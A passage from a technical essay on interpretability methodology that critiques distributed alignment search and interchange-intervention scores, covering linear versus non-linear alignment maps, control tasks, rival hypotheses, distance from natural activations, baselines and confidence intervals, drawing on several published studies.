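The linear search identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear search could not distinguish between the algorithms. This result matters more in practice than those from random weights, because researchers usually study trained networks that solve the task and want to know which of several algorithms the networks use. Untrained networks often scored above 0.8 on this task too under non-linear maps.

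### Keeping the map linear

The simplest response is to keep the restriction, and the experiment with known algorithms supports it. But Sutter and colleagues trained the networks in that experiment to keep each variable in a fixed group of neurons, the easiest arrangement for a linear map to find, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear search would perform on a network that stores its variables non-linearly.

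Some evidence suggests that such networks exist. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, and on language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. The last two examples are weaker objections than they seem, because a curved feature doesn't always require a non-linear alignment map. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and a linear map with an intervention size of two can swap the whole plane.

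A more serious objection is that linear maps can also create variables, as the diagonal direction did in the two-unit network described earlier. *Parasite Features* applies the same idea to the rule that a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are", which no English speaker follows. If one direction in a language model records the subject's gender and another controls the verb's number, swapping along a direction halfway between them can make the model appear to implement this rule.

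The same paper reports that DAS finds features of this kind in pretrained models, on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient, even with linear maps or rotations. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore does not remove the problem, but it does reduce it, because a parasite feature needs both directions to be present in the network already, while a complex non-linear map can compute what is missing.

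The restriction also makes some conclusions circular, because a search that can only find linear representations cannot show that a network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive because of how linear scores change during Pythia's training, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

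A second response is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. The idea comes from research on probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property itself, so high accuracy does not show that the network uses it. Researchers have proposed using control tasks to measure what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say none of these proposals ended the debate.

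Results across training show why it is useful to plot accuracy against the complexity of the alignment map. If a trained model reaches a perfect score with a one-layer map and its untrained copy needs eight layers, training has made the variable easier to use. The eight-layer score alone would hide this difference because both models can score perfectly at that depth, while a report of only the linear score would leave out the untrained model's improvement with more complex maps.

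The curve still gives no cut-off. A two-layer map that scores 95% and a linear map that scores 85% support different conclusions, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between them. Complexity is also hard to measure consistently. An orthogonal matrix for a wide layer can have more free parameters than a small RevNet, even though the RevNet can represent functions that the matrix cannot. And a simple map is not always the right one, because a network may use a complicated code.

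Counting bits works best against look-up maps, because their number of entries grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, while the description of a general rule stays the same length. This is consistent with the failed search for the first object's identity, where the RevNet could fit a thousand swaps but not a million. Counting bits offers less protection against a map that learns to compare objects, because that rule is short.

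### Requiring the map to generalise

Another response is to judge a map by how well it predicts new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues also conclude from the names experiment that generalisation should be central. This test has an advantage over a fixed limit on complexity because it assumes nothing about how the network stores its variables.

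How much a test on unseen data rules out depends on what is new in the test. In the untrained Pythia model, the map failed on new names because it had to learn something separate about each name. In the untrained equality network, the map still worked on new objects because it could learn the one rule that every object obeys. Sutter and colleagues list generalization as an open question, because the theorem looks like a result about overfitting, yet the learned maps often succeed on unseen data.

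The same weakness appears in the networks with known algorithms. Their inputs were also random vectors, and the non-linear map gave both algorithms almost perfect scores even on new test swaps. Generalising to new inputs of the same kind is therefore not enough to show which algorithm a network uses.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction* calls alignment maps "almost unconstrained" and proposes a different restriction, which is to take hypotheses from linguistic theory, such as rules for how sounds change next to each other. This would stop researchers from testing arbitrary algorithms until one fits. But the theorem also applies to well-motivated algorithms, so a sensible but false hypothesis could still score 100% under an unrestricted map.

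A stricter version of the names experiment would use unseen names to test a rival algorithm that also solves the task. Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on unseen names, the one based on the order of the names, and the trained model passed. This shows that the map could use something general that the model had learned about names, perhaps only its ability to repeat a name from the context. If the rival algorithm failed on the same names, that would be evidence for the first algorithm. If it also passed, the test would distinguish trained from untrained models but would not identify which algorithm the trained model uses.

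## Controls that change the labels, the hypothesis or the subspace

Tests on untrained networks show how much of a score the search can produce by itself. They cannot show which of several algorithms a trained network uses, or whether a swap relies on the network's normal way of working. The controls for these two questions keep the trained weights and change the labels, the hypothesis or the subspace.

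| What the researcher does | Result to expect if the finding is sound | False conclusion it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the counterfactual labels | Near chance, even on the pairs that the search fitted | A high score on fitted pairs must reflect real structure |
| Replaces the labels with arbitrary but consistent ones | Well below the score on the real task | The score measures the variable, when the search has memorised inputs or steered the output |
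| Tests a rival algorithm that also solves the task | About the share of pairs on which the two algorithms agree | The network uses this algorithm and not the other |
| Compares swapped activations with natural ones | No further apart than natural activations are from each other | The network normally works the way the swap does |

### Shuffled labels and random variables

In *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, Ming tested DAS on the trained BERT with two sets of wrong targets. For the first set, Ming shuffled the counterfactual labels among the MoNLI pairs. For the second, Ming replaced each example's values for negation and the word relation with two random true-or-false values and computed the counterfactual labels from those.

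| Target | IIA | DAS loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct high-level model | 0.952 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.507 | 679.7 |
| Random variables | 0.503 | 2372.5 |

Ming concludes that the matrix is not powerful enough to overfit arbitrary targets. The IIA figures support this only if they come from the pairs on which DAS fitted the matrix. On new pairs, a shuffled label is unrelated to anything the search could have learned, so if the two labels are equally common, it matches the network's answer half the time, whatever that answer is. A search that memorised all 24,000 training pairs would score 1.00 on those pairs but only 0.50 on new ones, the same as a search that memorised nothing.

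The post does not state whether the scores come from training or held-out pairs. If 0.507 is a training score, DAS fitted only about 170 more pairs than guessing would, which is strong evidence against memorisation. If it is a held-out score, Ming could have predicted it without running the experiment.

The losses could show whether DAS fitted the wrong targets, because DAS computes them on the training pairs, but the post gives no units. With batches of 64, one pass through the data takes 375 batches. If each reported loss is the sum of the batch averages over one pass, the loss per pair is about 0.21 for the correct model, 1.8 for shuffled labels and 6.3 for random variables. An even split between two answers gives a loss of 0.69, so on this reading DAS fitted neither wrong target. If each reported loss covers all five passes, the loss for shuffled labels is only 0.36 per pair. To get that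 far below 0.69, DAS would have to memorise many of the labels.

The one-pass reading is more plausible, because the five-pass reading implies a loss of 0.04 per pair for the correct model, which would be surprisingly low for an IIA of 0.952. Losses far above 0.69 are also possible, because the frozen BERT gives confident answers and a confident mistake produces a large loss. But neither reading explains why the loss for random variables is three and a half times the loss for shuffled labels. Reporting IIA on the fitted pairs would make it unnecessary to guess from the losses.

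A held-out test with shuffled labels can still reveal a programming error that leaks the test labels into the search, but it is a poor substitute for the floors because its score can be too low. In the two-bit conjunction task, an untouched run matches 75% of the real counterfactual labels but only 62.5% of shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the link between the base's answer and the label.

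Shuffled labels are also unusually hard to memorise. The same sentence can appear in several pairs with conflicting labels, so the search would have to learn every combination of base and source separately. A fairer test of memorisation uses arbitrary labels that stay the same each time an input appears.

### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed such a test for probing classifiers. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random category and use it wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence.

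No rule of English connects words to these categories, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. Each word always has the same category, so a probe that has memorised a word's category can also label that word correctly in new sentences. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. Held-out accuracy on a control task can therefore measure the probe's capacity to memorise, unlike held-out accuracy on shuffled labels.

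Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

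The non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the random control task. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units makes memorising harder and barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, one non-linear probe did slightly better on the control than on the real task (93.0% against 92.3%).

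Selectivity also depends on the activations, which complicates its use as a measure of the probe. A linear probe is slightly more accurate at tagging from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity, which is all the control task requires, is easier to read from the first layer.

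Later work raised this as an objection. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random categories, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. The control gives each word only one category, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to the control is therefore a look-up table that guesses the most common category for unknown words.

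Given these objections, selectivity may be low because a layer stores word identities clearly. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. But high selectivity is not enough to support claims about the network's algorithm, because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

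### Control tasks for swaps

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 tasks on English grammar, each made of sentence pairs that differ in one feature. For example, after "The author near the senators", the next word should be "is", and after "The authors near the senators" it should be "are". They copy the activation's value along a single direction from one run into the other and check whether the model's preference changes. They tested DAS and six other methods of choosing the direction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

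Arora and colleagues do not use IIA. They measure how far the swap moves the odds between the two possible next words:

$$\text{effect} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{swap}}(y_s)}{p_{\text{swap}}(y_b)}\right)$$

Here y_b is the correct word for the base and y_s is the correct word for the source. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and the reverse after it, the effect is log 64, or about 4.2. If the probabilities after the swap are instead 0.5 and 0.4, the effect is about 1.9, though the swap would count as a failure under IIA because "is" remains more likely. An effect of zero means that the swap did not change the odds.

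The score for each model and method is taken at the best position in the sentence at each layer, then averaged over layers and tasks. The directions were fitted on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others.

One control task replaces the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the replacements.

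| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: linear probe | Effect: difference in means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: linear probe | Selectivity: difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
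| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest effect at every model size, but linear probes are more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. At 1.4 billion parameters and above, even the difference in means (the average activation for one class minus the average for the other) is more selective than DAS. Principal component analysis and clustering, which ignore the labels, score well below these three methods on both measures in all but the smallest models, and random directions score close to zero. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

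That conclusion is sound, but the ranking by selectivity favours the other methods. A probe learns only to separate the two classes of sentence, and the control task does not change those classes. The probe therefore finds the same direction when "he" is renamed to "dog", and that direction was not trained to make the model predict "dog" or "give". Its effect on the control task should be near zero by design. DAS fits a new direction for the new words, so only DAS could do well on the control.

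The control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, in which the probe has to memorise an arbitrary grouping of words. In CausalGym the grouping is real and only the outputs are arbitrary, so DAS can use the sentence's true gender feature to steer the model towards an unnatural pair of words. A strong control effect therefore shows that DAS can steer the output freely, but not that the feature is missing or that DAS memorised the examples.

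The measure compares the two words only with each other, so a strong effect also does not mean that the model would produce "dog". Both words can stay improbable while the ratio of their probabilities changes a great deal.

Arora and colleagues took the replacement words from the Alpaca study, in which Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of an untrained LLaMA, the model on which Alpaca is based. They found alignments with an IIA of up to 69% on the price task, where a constant answer would score 66%, and could also shift the model's output towards "dog" and "give". These alignments scored 0% both on prompts changed as in the study's other robustness checks and on a second untrained LLaMA with different random weights.

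A version of Hewitt and Liang's control that works with IIA would keep the real answer words but group the inputs arbitrarily. In the gender task, the researcher could assign each name to "he" or "she" at random, keep the assignment fixed and compute the counterfactual labels from it. High accuracy on names from the training set would show that the search can learn a separate value for each name. Accuracy on names outside the training set should be at chance, which would confirm that the search had learned no general rule.

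The choice of arbitrary labels for a control depends on which shortcuts the search could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes for the layers in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The probes must therefore have used information other than position.

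### Rival algorithms

Random labels are easy to reject because nobody believes in them. Ming acknowledges having tested only obviously wrong models and suggests plausible wrong ones as a stronger test. The DAS paper already contains some. Geiger and colleagues fitted a separate matrix for each of three hypotheses per task. The table gives the best training score over all the sizes they tried:

| Task | Hypothesis | First layer tested | Second | Third |
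|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality (layers 1, 2, 3) | Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| | Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| | Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| MoNLI (layers 7, 9, 11) | Negation and word relation | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | Word relation only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Identity of one word | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.99 for the left equality doesn't count against the hypothesis with both equalities. A network that stores both also stores the left one, so both hypotheses should score high. The same applies to the word relation in MoNLI. Such a hypothesis tests whether the network implements part of the algorithm, and it often scores slightly higher because it requires less of the network.

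The identity of the first object does compete with the equalities, and its score stays near 0.50. At the input itself, this hypothesis is trivially true because replacing the first object's four numbers with the source's makes the network answer for the new object, so IIA is 100%. One layer later, DAS found no rotation that does the same. The control therefore rules out the idea that the matrix can make this layer fit any algorithm that solves the task. It shows only that DAS found no linear swap that carries the object's identity, so the layer may still contain it.

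In MoNLI, the rival hypothesis about a single word reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.96. In the follow-up search described earlier, Geiger and colleagues looked for word identity inside the coordinates matched to the word relation, training on the counterfactual labels for word identity. This search reached 0.98 with half as many coordinates.

They took the result as evidence that BERT stores the two words, but the way they built the pairs allows another explanation. Suppose the base changes "trees" to "elms", and the hypothesis is that the swap replaces only the second word. The new word must be more general or more specific than "trees" for the correct label to be clear. If the source changes "flowers" to "plants", the swap should produce the relation between "trees" and "plants", which is entailment. But "flowers" also entails "plants", so a swap that transferred only the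 relation between the source's words would give the same answer.

A source that changes "organisms" to "plants" would separate the two hypotheses, because "trees" entails "plants" and "organisms" does not. Geiger and colleagues do not report how often the two hypotheses disagree in their data. A general word like "plants" is probably the more general word in most of its pairs, so the hypotheses may agree often. In that case, some or most of the 0.98 could come from the word relation itself.

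The share of pairs on which a rival hypothesis agrees with the favoured one is a useful reference for the rival's score. If a swap moves exactly the variable in the favoured hypothesis, and there are only two possible answers, the rival's score on the same coordinates equals that share. The whole-layer floor is the special case where the rival hypothesis is that the layer already holds the final answer. A search fitted separately to the rival may find better coordinates and exceed the share. Scoring both hypotheses only on pairs where they disagree gives a clearer comparison than comparing two high averages over all pairs.

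Wu and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how Alpaca decides whether a price lies between two bounds. They also measured how each scores with a random rotation in place of the learned one:

| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | Random rotation, about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One such check for each bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
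| The pair of bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap between the accepted and rejected hypotheses is wider than the difference in raw scores, because the rejected ones have a higher baseline. Geiger and colleagues advise ranking models by IIA to judge which is the better approximation, but that works only if the hypotheses have similar baselines. The rejected variables are also harder to swap well, because a midpoint can take many values and a small error may change the answer, whereas a check has only two values.

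The Alpaca study also includes a location control. Wu and colleagues ran the search at the token just before the price, where they expected to find nothing. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so at that token it cannot have compared the price with either bound. But it has already processed both bounds and could represent their midpoint or the interval, so the location is not a clean control for those two variables.

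If two incompatible algorithms both score high even on pairs where they disagree, at least one of the alignments scores high because of the search, as happened with the non-linear maps in the previous section. If they disagree on too few pairs, there is not enough data to tell them apart. Both algorithms can also be correct at different levels of detail. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that such ambiguity is common in small networks trained on logical functions. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with several different subspaces. Rejecting rival algorithms therefore narrows the possibilities but does not show that the remaining algorithm is the only one that fits.

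### Swaps through inactive pathways

Even if the algorithm is right, the swap may not use the network's own mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway and so make the output behave as if a feature had changed. In the two-unit network in the third section, for example, the diagonal swap sends the first unit's unused information through the second unit, which normally never varies.

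One test removes the part of the direction that has no effect on the output. In the two-unit network, this leaves only the second unit. Its value is 0.1 in every run, so the swap changes nothing and IIA drops from 75% to the floor of 50%.

A correct direction can fail the same test. Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of DAS argued in a 2024 reply that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition that Makelov and colleagues use. In the conjunction network with the 20-degree rotation, for example, the output depends only on H₁ + H₂, so the difference between the two units has no effect. The correct direction for the first input, (0.94, 0.34), has about 18% of its squared length along that difference. Without this part, the swap copies the source's entire sum, so the network returns the source's answer and IIA drops from 100% to the whole-layer floor of 75%.

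The two networks differ in how the part that affects the output behaves in ordinary runs. In the conjunction network, this part is H₁ + H₂, which rises by 1.28 whenever the first input changes from 0 to 1, while in the other network it is the second unit, which stays constant. A researcher should therefore check whether the part that affects the output varies with the variable when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues likewise do not reject subspace swaps in general, and discuss what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful.

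### Distance from natural activations

In the conjunction network, every successful swap of the first input produces the activations of a real input, whereas in the two-unit network the swap gives the second unit values that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how common such departures from real activations are and when they matter.

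Swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce an unnatural one because of geometry alone. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem for every possible swap.

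They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one set of points has to move to match another, to measure how far swaps in language models depart from natural activations. On the Alpaca task, they compared the activations after each Boundless DAS swap with natural activations from an input that has the variable values the swap should produce. The distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They found the same for sparse autoencoders and for swaps that add the difference between two class averages.

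Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the layer's output, so it does not affect claims about that output. It can still affect claims about how individual neurons contribute to it.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a departure from natural activations is misleading. The network classifies an input as A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between classes to one of the B inputs activates only the third unit, and the network classifies the result as A with a score of 0.5. One of the natural A inputs also scores exactly 0.5, so the output doesn't show that the intervention worked through a different unit.

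As a check, they move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The third unit then switches off and the answer is no longer "A", which supports their diagnosis. However, the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A states, and the network does not classify that midpoint as A either. An intervention can therefore fail this check because the mixture itself is unnatural.

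A departure can leave the answer unchanged in one context and change it in another. In an extension of the example, the later layer receives a further input, the context, and the network normally cannot answer "C" when the context value is below 1. After the same intervention, it answers "A" for context values below 0.75 and "C" for values above 0.75. A test set with only values below 0.75 would therefore give a perfect score. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far swaps move activations from their natural range and test the swaps in varied contexts.

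They also try to reduce the departures during the search. For each swap, they average natural activations from inputs with the intended variable values, and add a loss term that penalises the swapped activations' distance and angle from this average. On the Alpaca task, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA, so at least some of the departure was unnecessary for the score.

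The second experiment used artificial activations with ten classes, two relevant dimensions and sixteen noise dimensions. Replacing the usual DAS loss with a version of the new loss cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, but IIA rose only from 0.997 to 0.999.

The distance did help predict how well an alignment worked on classes outside its training set. Across 30 training runs, it accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. The slope was modest, with IIA about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. The runs also differed in the loss they used, so distance may not be the direct cause.

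Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. The measure protects even less against flexible non-linear maps. The look-up map in the previous section returned the activations (1, 3) for a swap whose intended input naturally produces (1, 2), but it could have returned (1, 2.001). The swapped activations would then be almost indistinguishable from natural ones, and the map would still contain the answer to every swap.

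## How large a margin over the baselines means something

An IIA of 0.80 is 30 points above the floor if the task is equality of two bits, but only 5 points above it if the task is conjunction. The normalised score expresses the margin as a share of the distance between the floor and the best attainable score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

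To rescale a score, subtract the floor and divide by the difference between the ceiling and the floor. With a ceiling of 1, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.60 if the floor is 0.50 and 0.20 if the floor is 0.75. The online explainer *Interchange Interventions & DAS* recommends this calculation because some outputs flip without a useful swap, and even a perfect swap may not flip every output it should.

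If several floors apply, the highest is the fairest choice, since each is a way of scoring without the hypothesised variable. The ceiling is either 1 or the network's task accuracy. Wu and colleagues coloured their Alpaca results on a scale of this kind, with the task accuracy of 0.85 as the ceiling. Their caption names two different floors, a constant answer and a random rotation. The random rotation gives these normalised scores:

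| Hypothesised variable | Raw IIA | Floor | Normalised, ceiling 0.85 | Normalised, ceiling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| One check for each bound | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The bounds as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The scores for the two rejected hypotheses, the midpoint and the interval, still cover a quarter to a half of the available range. The search itself could account for some of that, so running the same search in an untrained network would give a stricter baseline.

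Using an untrained network's accuracy as the floor is stricter, but it can make the normalised score useless. With eight-layer non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached almost 100% in untrained Pythia models, so the gap between the floor and 100%, which the score is divided by, is close to zero. If an untrained network scores 0.98 and a trained one 0.99, the normalised score is 0.50, and it drops to 0.25 if the trained network's accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The researcher then needs a harder test, such as one with names that were not used to train the map, or a simpler map.

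Normalising also magnifies uncertainty. With a floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 1, an uncertainty of 0.03 in the raw score becomes 0.12 in the normalised score.

### Sampling error

If a test uses n pairs with no inputs in common, the 95% interval around a score p is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Independent pairs | Interval near 0.50 | Interval near 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | ±12 points | ±7 points |
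| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 1,920 | ±2.2 | ±1.3 |
| 19,200 | ±0.7 | ±0.4 |

The last two rows are the sizes of the test sets that Geiger and colleagues built for MoNLI and hierarchical equality. The formula is unreliable near 0 and 1. For 64 successes in 64 pairs, it gives an interval of zero width, although an alignment with a true success rate of 95% would produce that result about 4% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable at these extremes.

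A calculated floor has no sampling error, but a measured baseline does. If a learned alignment and a random one both score near 0.50 on separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about ±4.4 percentage points.

Testing the learned and random alignments on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs on which they agree cancel out. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the learned alignment alone succeeds on 60 and the random one alone succeeds on 30. The margin is 3 points, with an interval of about ±1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With separate test sets, the same margin would be inconclusive.

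### Pairs that share inputs

Scoring every possible pairing of 1,000 inputs means scoring a million pairs. For that many pairs, the formula above would give an interval of less than a tenth of a point. This is far too narrow because the pairs are not independent, and one unusual input affects about 2,000 of them.

In the earlier example, 51 of 1,000 inputs spoil every swap they take part in and all other swaps succeed, so IIA is 90%. Another sample of 1,000 inputs might contain 40 or 65 bad ones, and IIA would then be 92% or 87%. The correct interval is about ±2.6 points, more than forty times as wide as the formula gives for a million independent pairs.

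Resampling inputs instead of pairs solves this problem. The researcher draws 1,000 inputs from the original list with replacement, recomputes IIA from the pairs among them, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the confidence interval. The researcher should exclude pairs that combine an input with a copy of itself, unless the original score also paired inputs with themselves.

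Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applies the same principle to addition problems. One experiment yields 518 measurements from 73 problems, and Dalton computes the intervals by resampling whole problems.

In language tasks, the repeated unit may be a name or an occupation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* builds each dataset of 14,400 examples from 60 occupations and sets aside a fifth for evaluation. That is 2,880 examples, or about 48 per occupation. If N examples fall into groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the data are worth about

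$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce 2,880 to about 500 and widen the interval near 0.50 from ±1.8 points to ±4.4.

All these intervals describe how well one fixed alignment would do on new inputs. They leave out the variation between searches and between trained networks, which can be larger.

### The best of many attempts

If three independent runs are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed luck, the best run exceeds the mean by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Ming's three runs on BERT had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the expected gap from luck alone is about 3.5 points, and the actual gap was 4.7.

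The expected excess grows with the number of attempts. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten, 1.9 for twenty-one (seven layers with three runs each) and 2.5 for a hundred. Searching over token positions and intervention sizes multiplies the number of attempts. The actual excess is usually smaller, because attempts scored on the same pairs have partly correlated random errors, and some layers are clearly worse than others.

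The raw score of 0.80 is 5 percentage points above the floor of 0.75. With 1,000 independent pairs, the sampling error in that score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If 0.80 is the best of 21 equally good attempts, choosing the best could account for about 2.4 of the 5 points.

The highest-scoring of several alignment attempts may have won because it was lucky with the test pairs or because gradient descent found a better alignment. Selecting the attempt on one set of pairs and reporting its score on another removes the first advantage but not the second. The second is acceptable if the question is whether a good alignment exists, but a baseline that gets one attempt can't be compared fairly with the best of 21. Every baseline needs the same number of layers, positions, sizes and runs, and its best attempt should be selected on the same set of pairs.

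Besides testing DAS, Dalton tried copying whole activations between problems, and used only 16 problems to choose among 93 combinations of 31 places in the network and three lengths of text. The chosen combination had practically no effect on 64 new problems. It shifted the log-probability towards the predicted digit by −0.006 in one version of the model and −0.016 in the other, and never produced the full predicted answer.

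*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares interventions on labelled features inside a network with interventions on random features, though it does not use IIA. It tunes both kinds of intervention in the same way and uses the best random result as the baseline. Tuning the baseline narrows the gap in success rates by at most 7 points, and the labelled features stay ahead in every subject area.

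A random baseline also needs enough draws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a subspace while fine-tuning a model and compares the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. The paper acknowledges that its three training runs for this control all used the same random subspace, so it has only one draw. A learned subspace that is no better than a random one would still beat all r random draws with probability 1/(r + 1), which is 1 in 4 for three draws and 1 in 20 for nineteen.

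According to the same paper, matching the size is not enough to show that a particular direction matters. A random subspace captures a much smaller share of the activations than the learned one, so the model may respond to the learned one merely because it uses those directions for something. For IIA, a second control could use random subspaces that carry as much of the difference between base and source activations as the learned one does.

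### Carrying in addition

Dalton used Boundless DAS to test whether the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stores the carry entering a column as it works through a four-digit addition. The model's developers released copies from several stages of its training, and Dalton compared the copy after supervised fine-tuning with the final model, which also went through preference training and reinforcement learning.

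Dalton chose the pairs so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, nothing carries into the tens column in 1232 + 1143 = 2375, so swapping in the carry from a problem whose units add up to 15 should change the answer to 2385. A swap counts as a success only if the model generates the whole predicted answer.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
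|---|---|---|
| Exact predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

With 64 held-out pairs, 1.6% is one success (Wilson interval 0.3% to 8%) and 12.5% is eight (6.5% to 23%). Every held-out percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 64 except 90.3%, which would fit 56 out of 62, so two answers may be missing from that row.

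A run with no intervention that solves the base problem scores zero, because every pair requires a new digit. A stricter baseline is a swap that replaces the target digit with one of the other nine at random and leaves the rest unchanged. It would succeed on 1 pair in 9 (11.1%), or about seven of the 64, so eight successes is about what this baseline would get.

But according to the table, the target digit changed in only nine pairs for the final model. Nine random changes would produce about one correct answer, and the chance of eight or more is roughly one in five million. If the row counts every change, the swap rarely had an effect but was almost always right when it did. The appropriate random baseline is then 14.1% divided by nine, or 1.6%.

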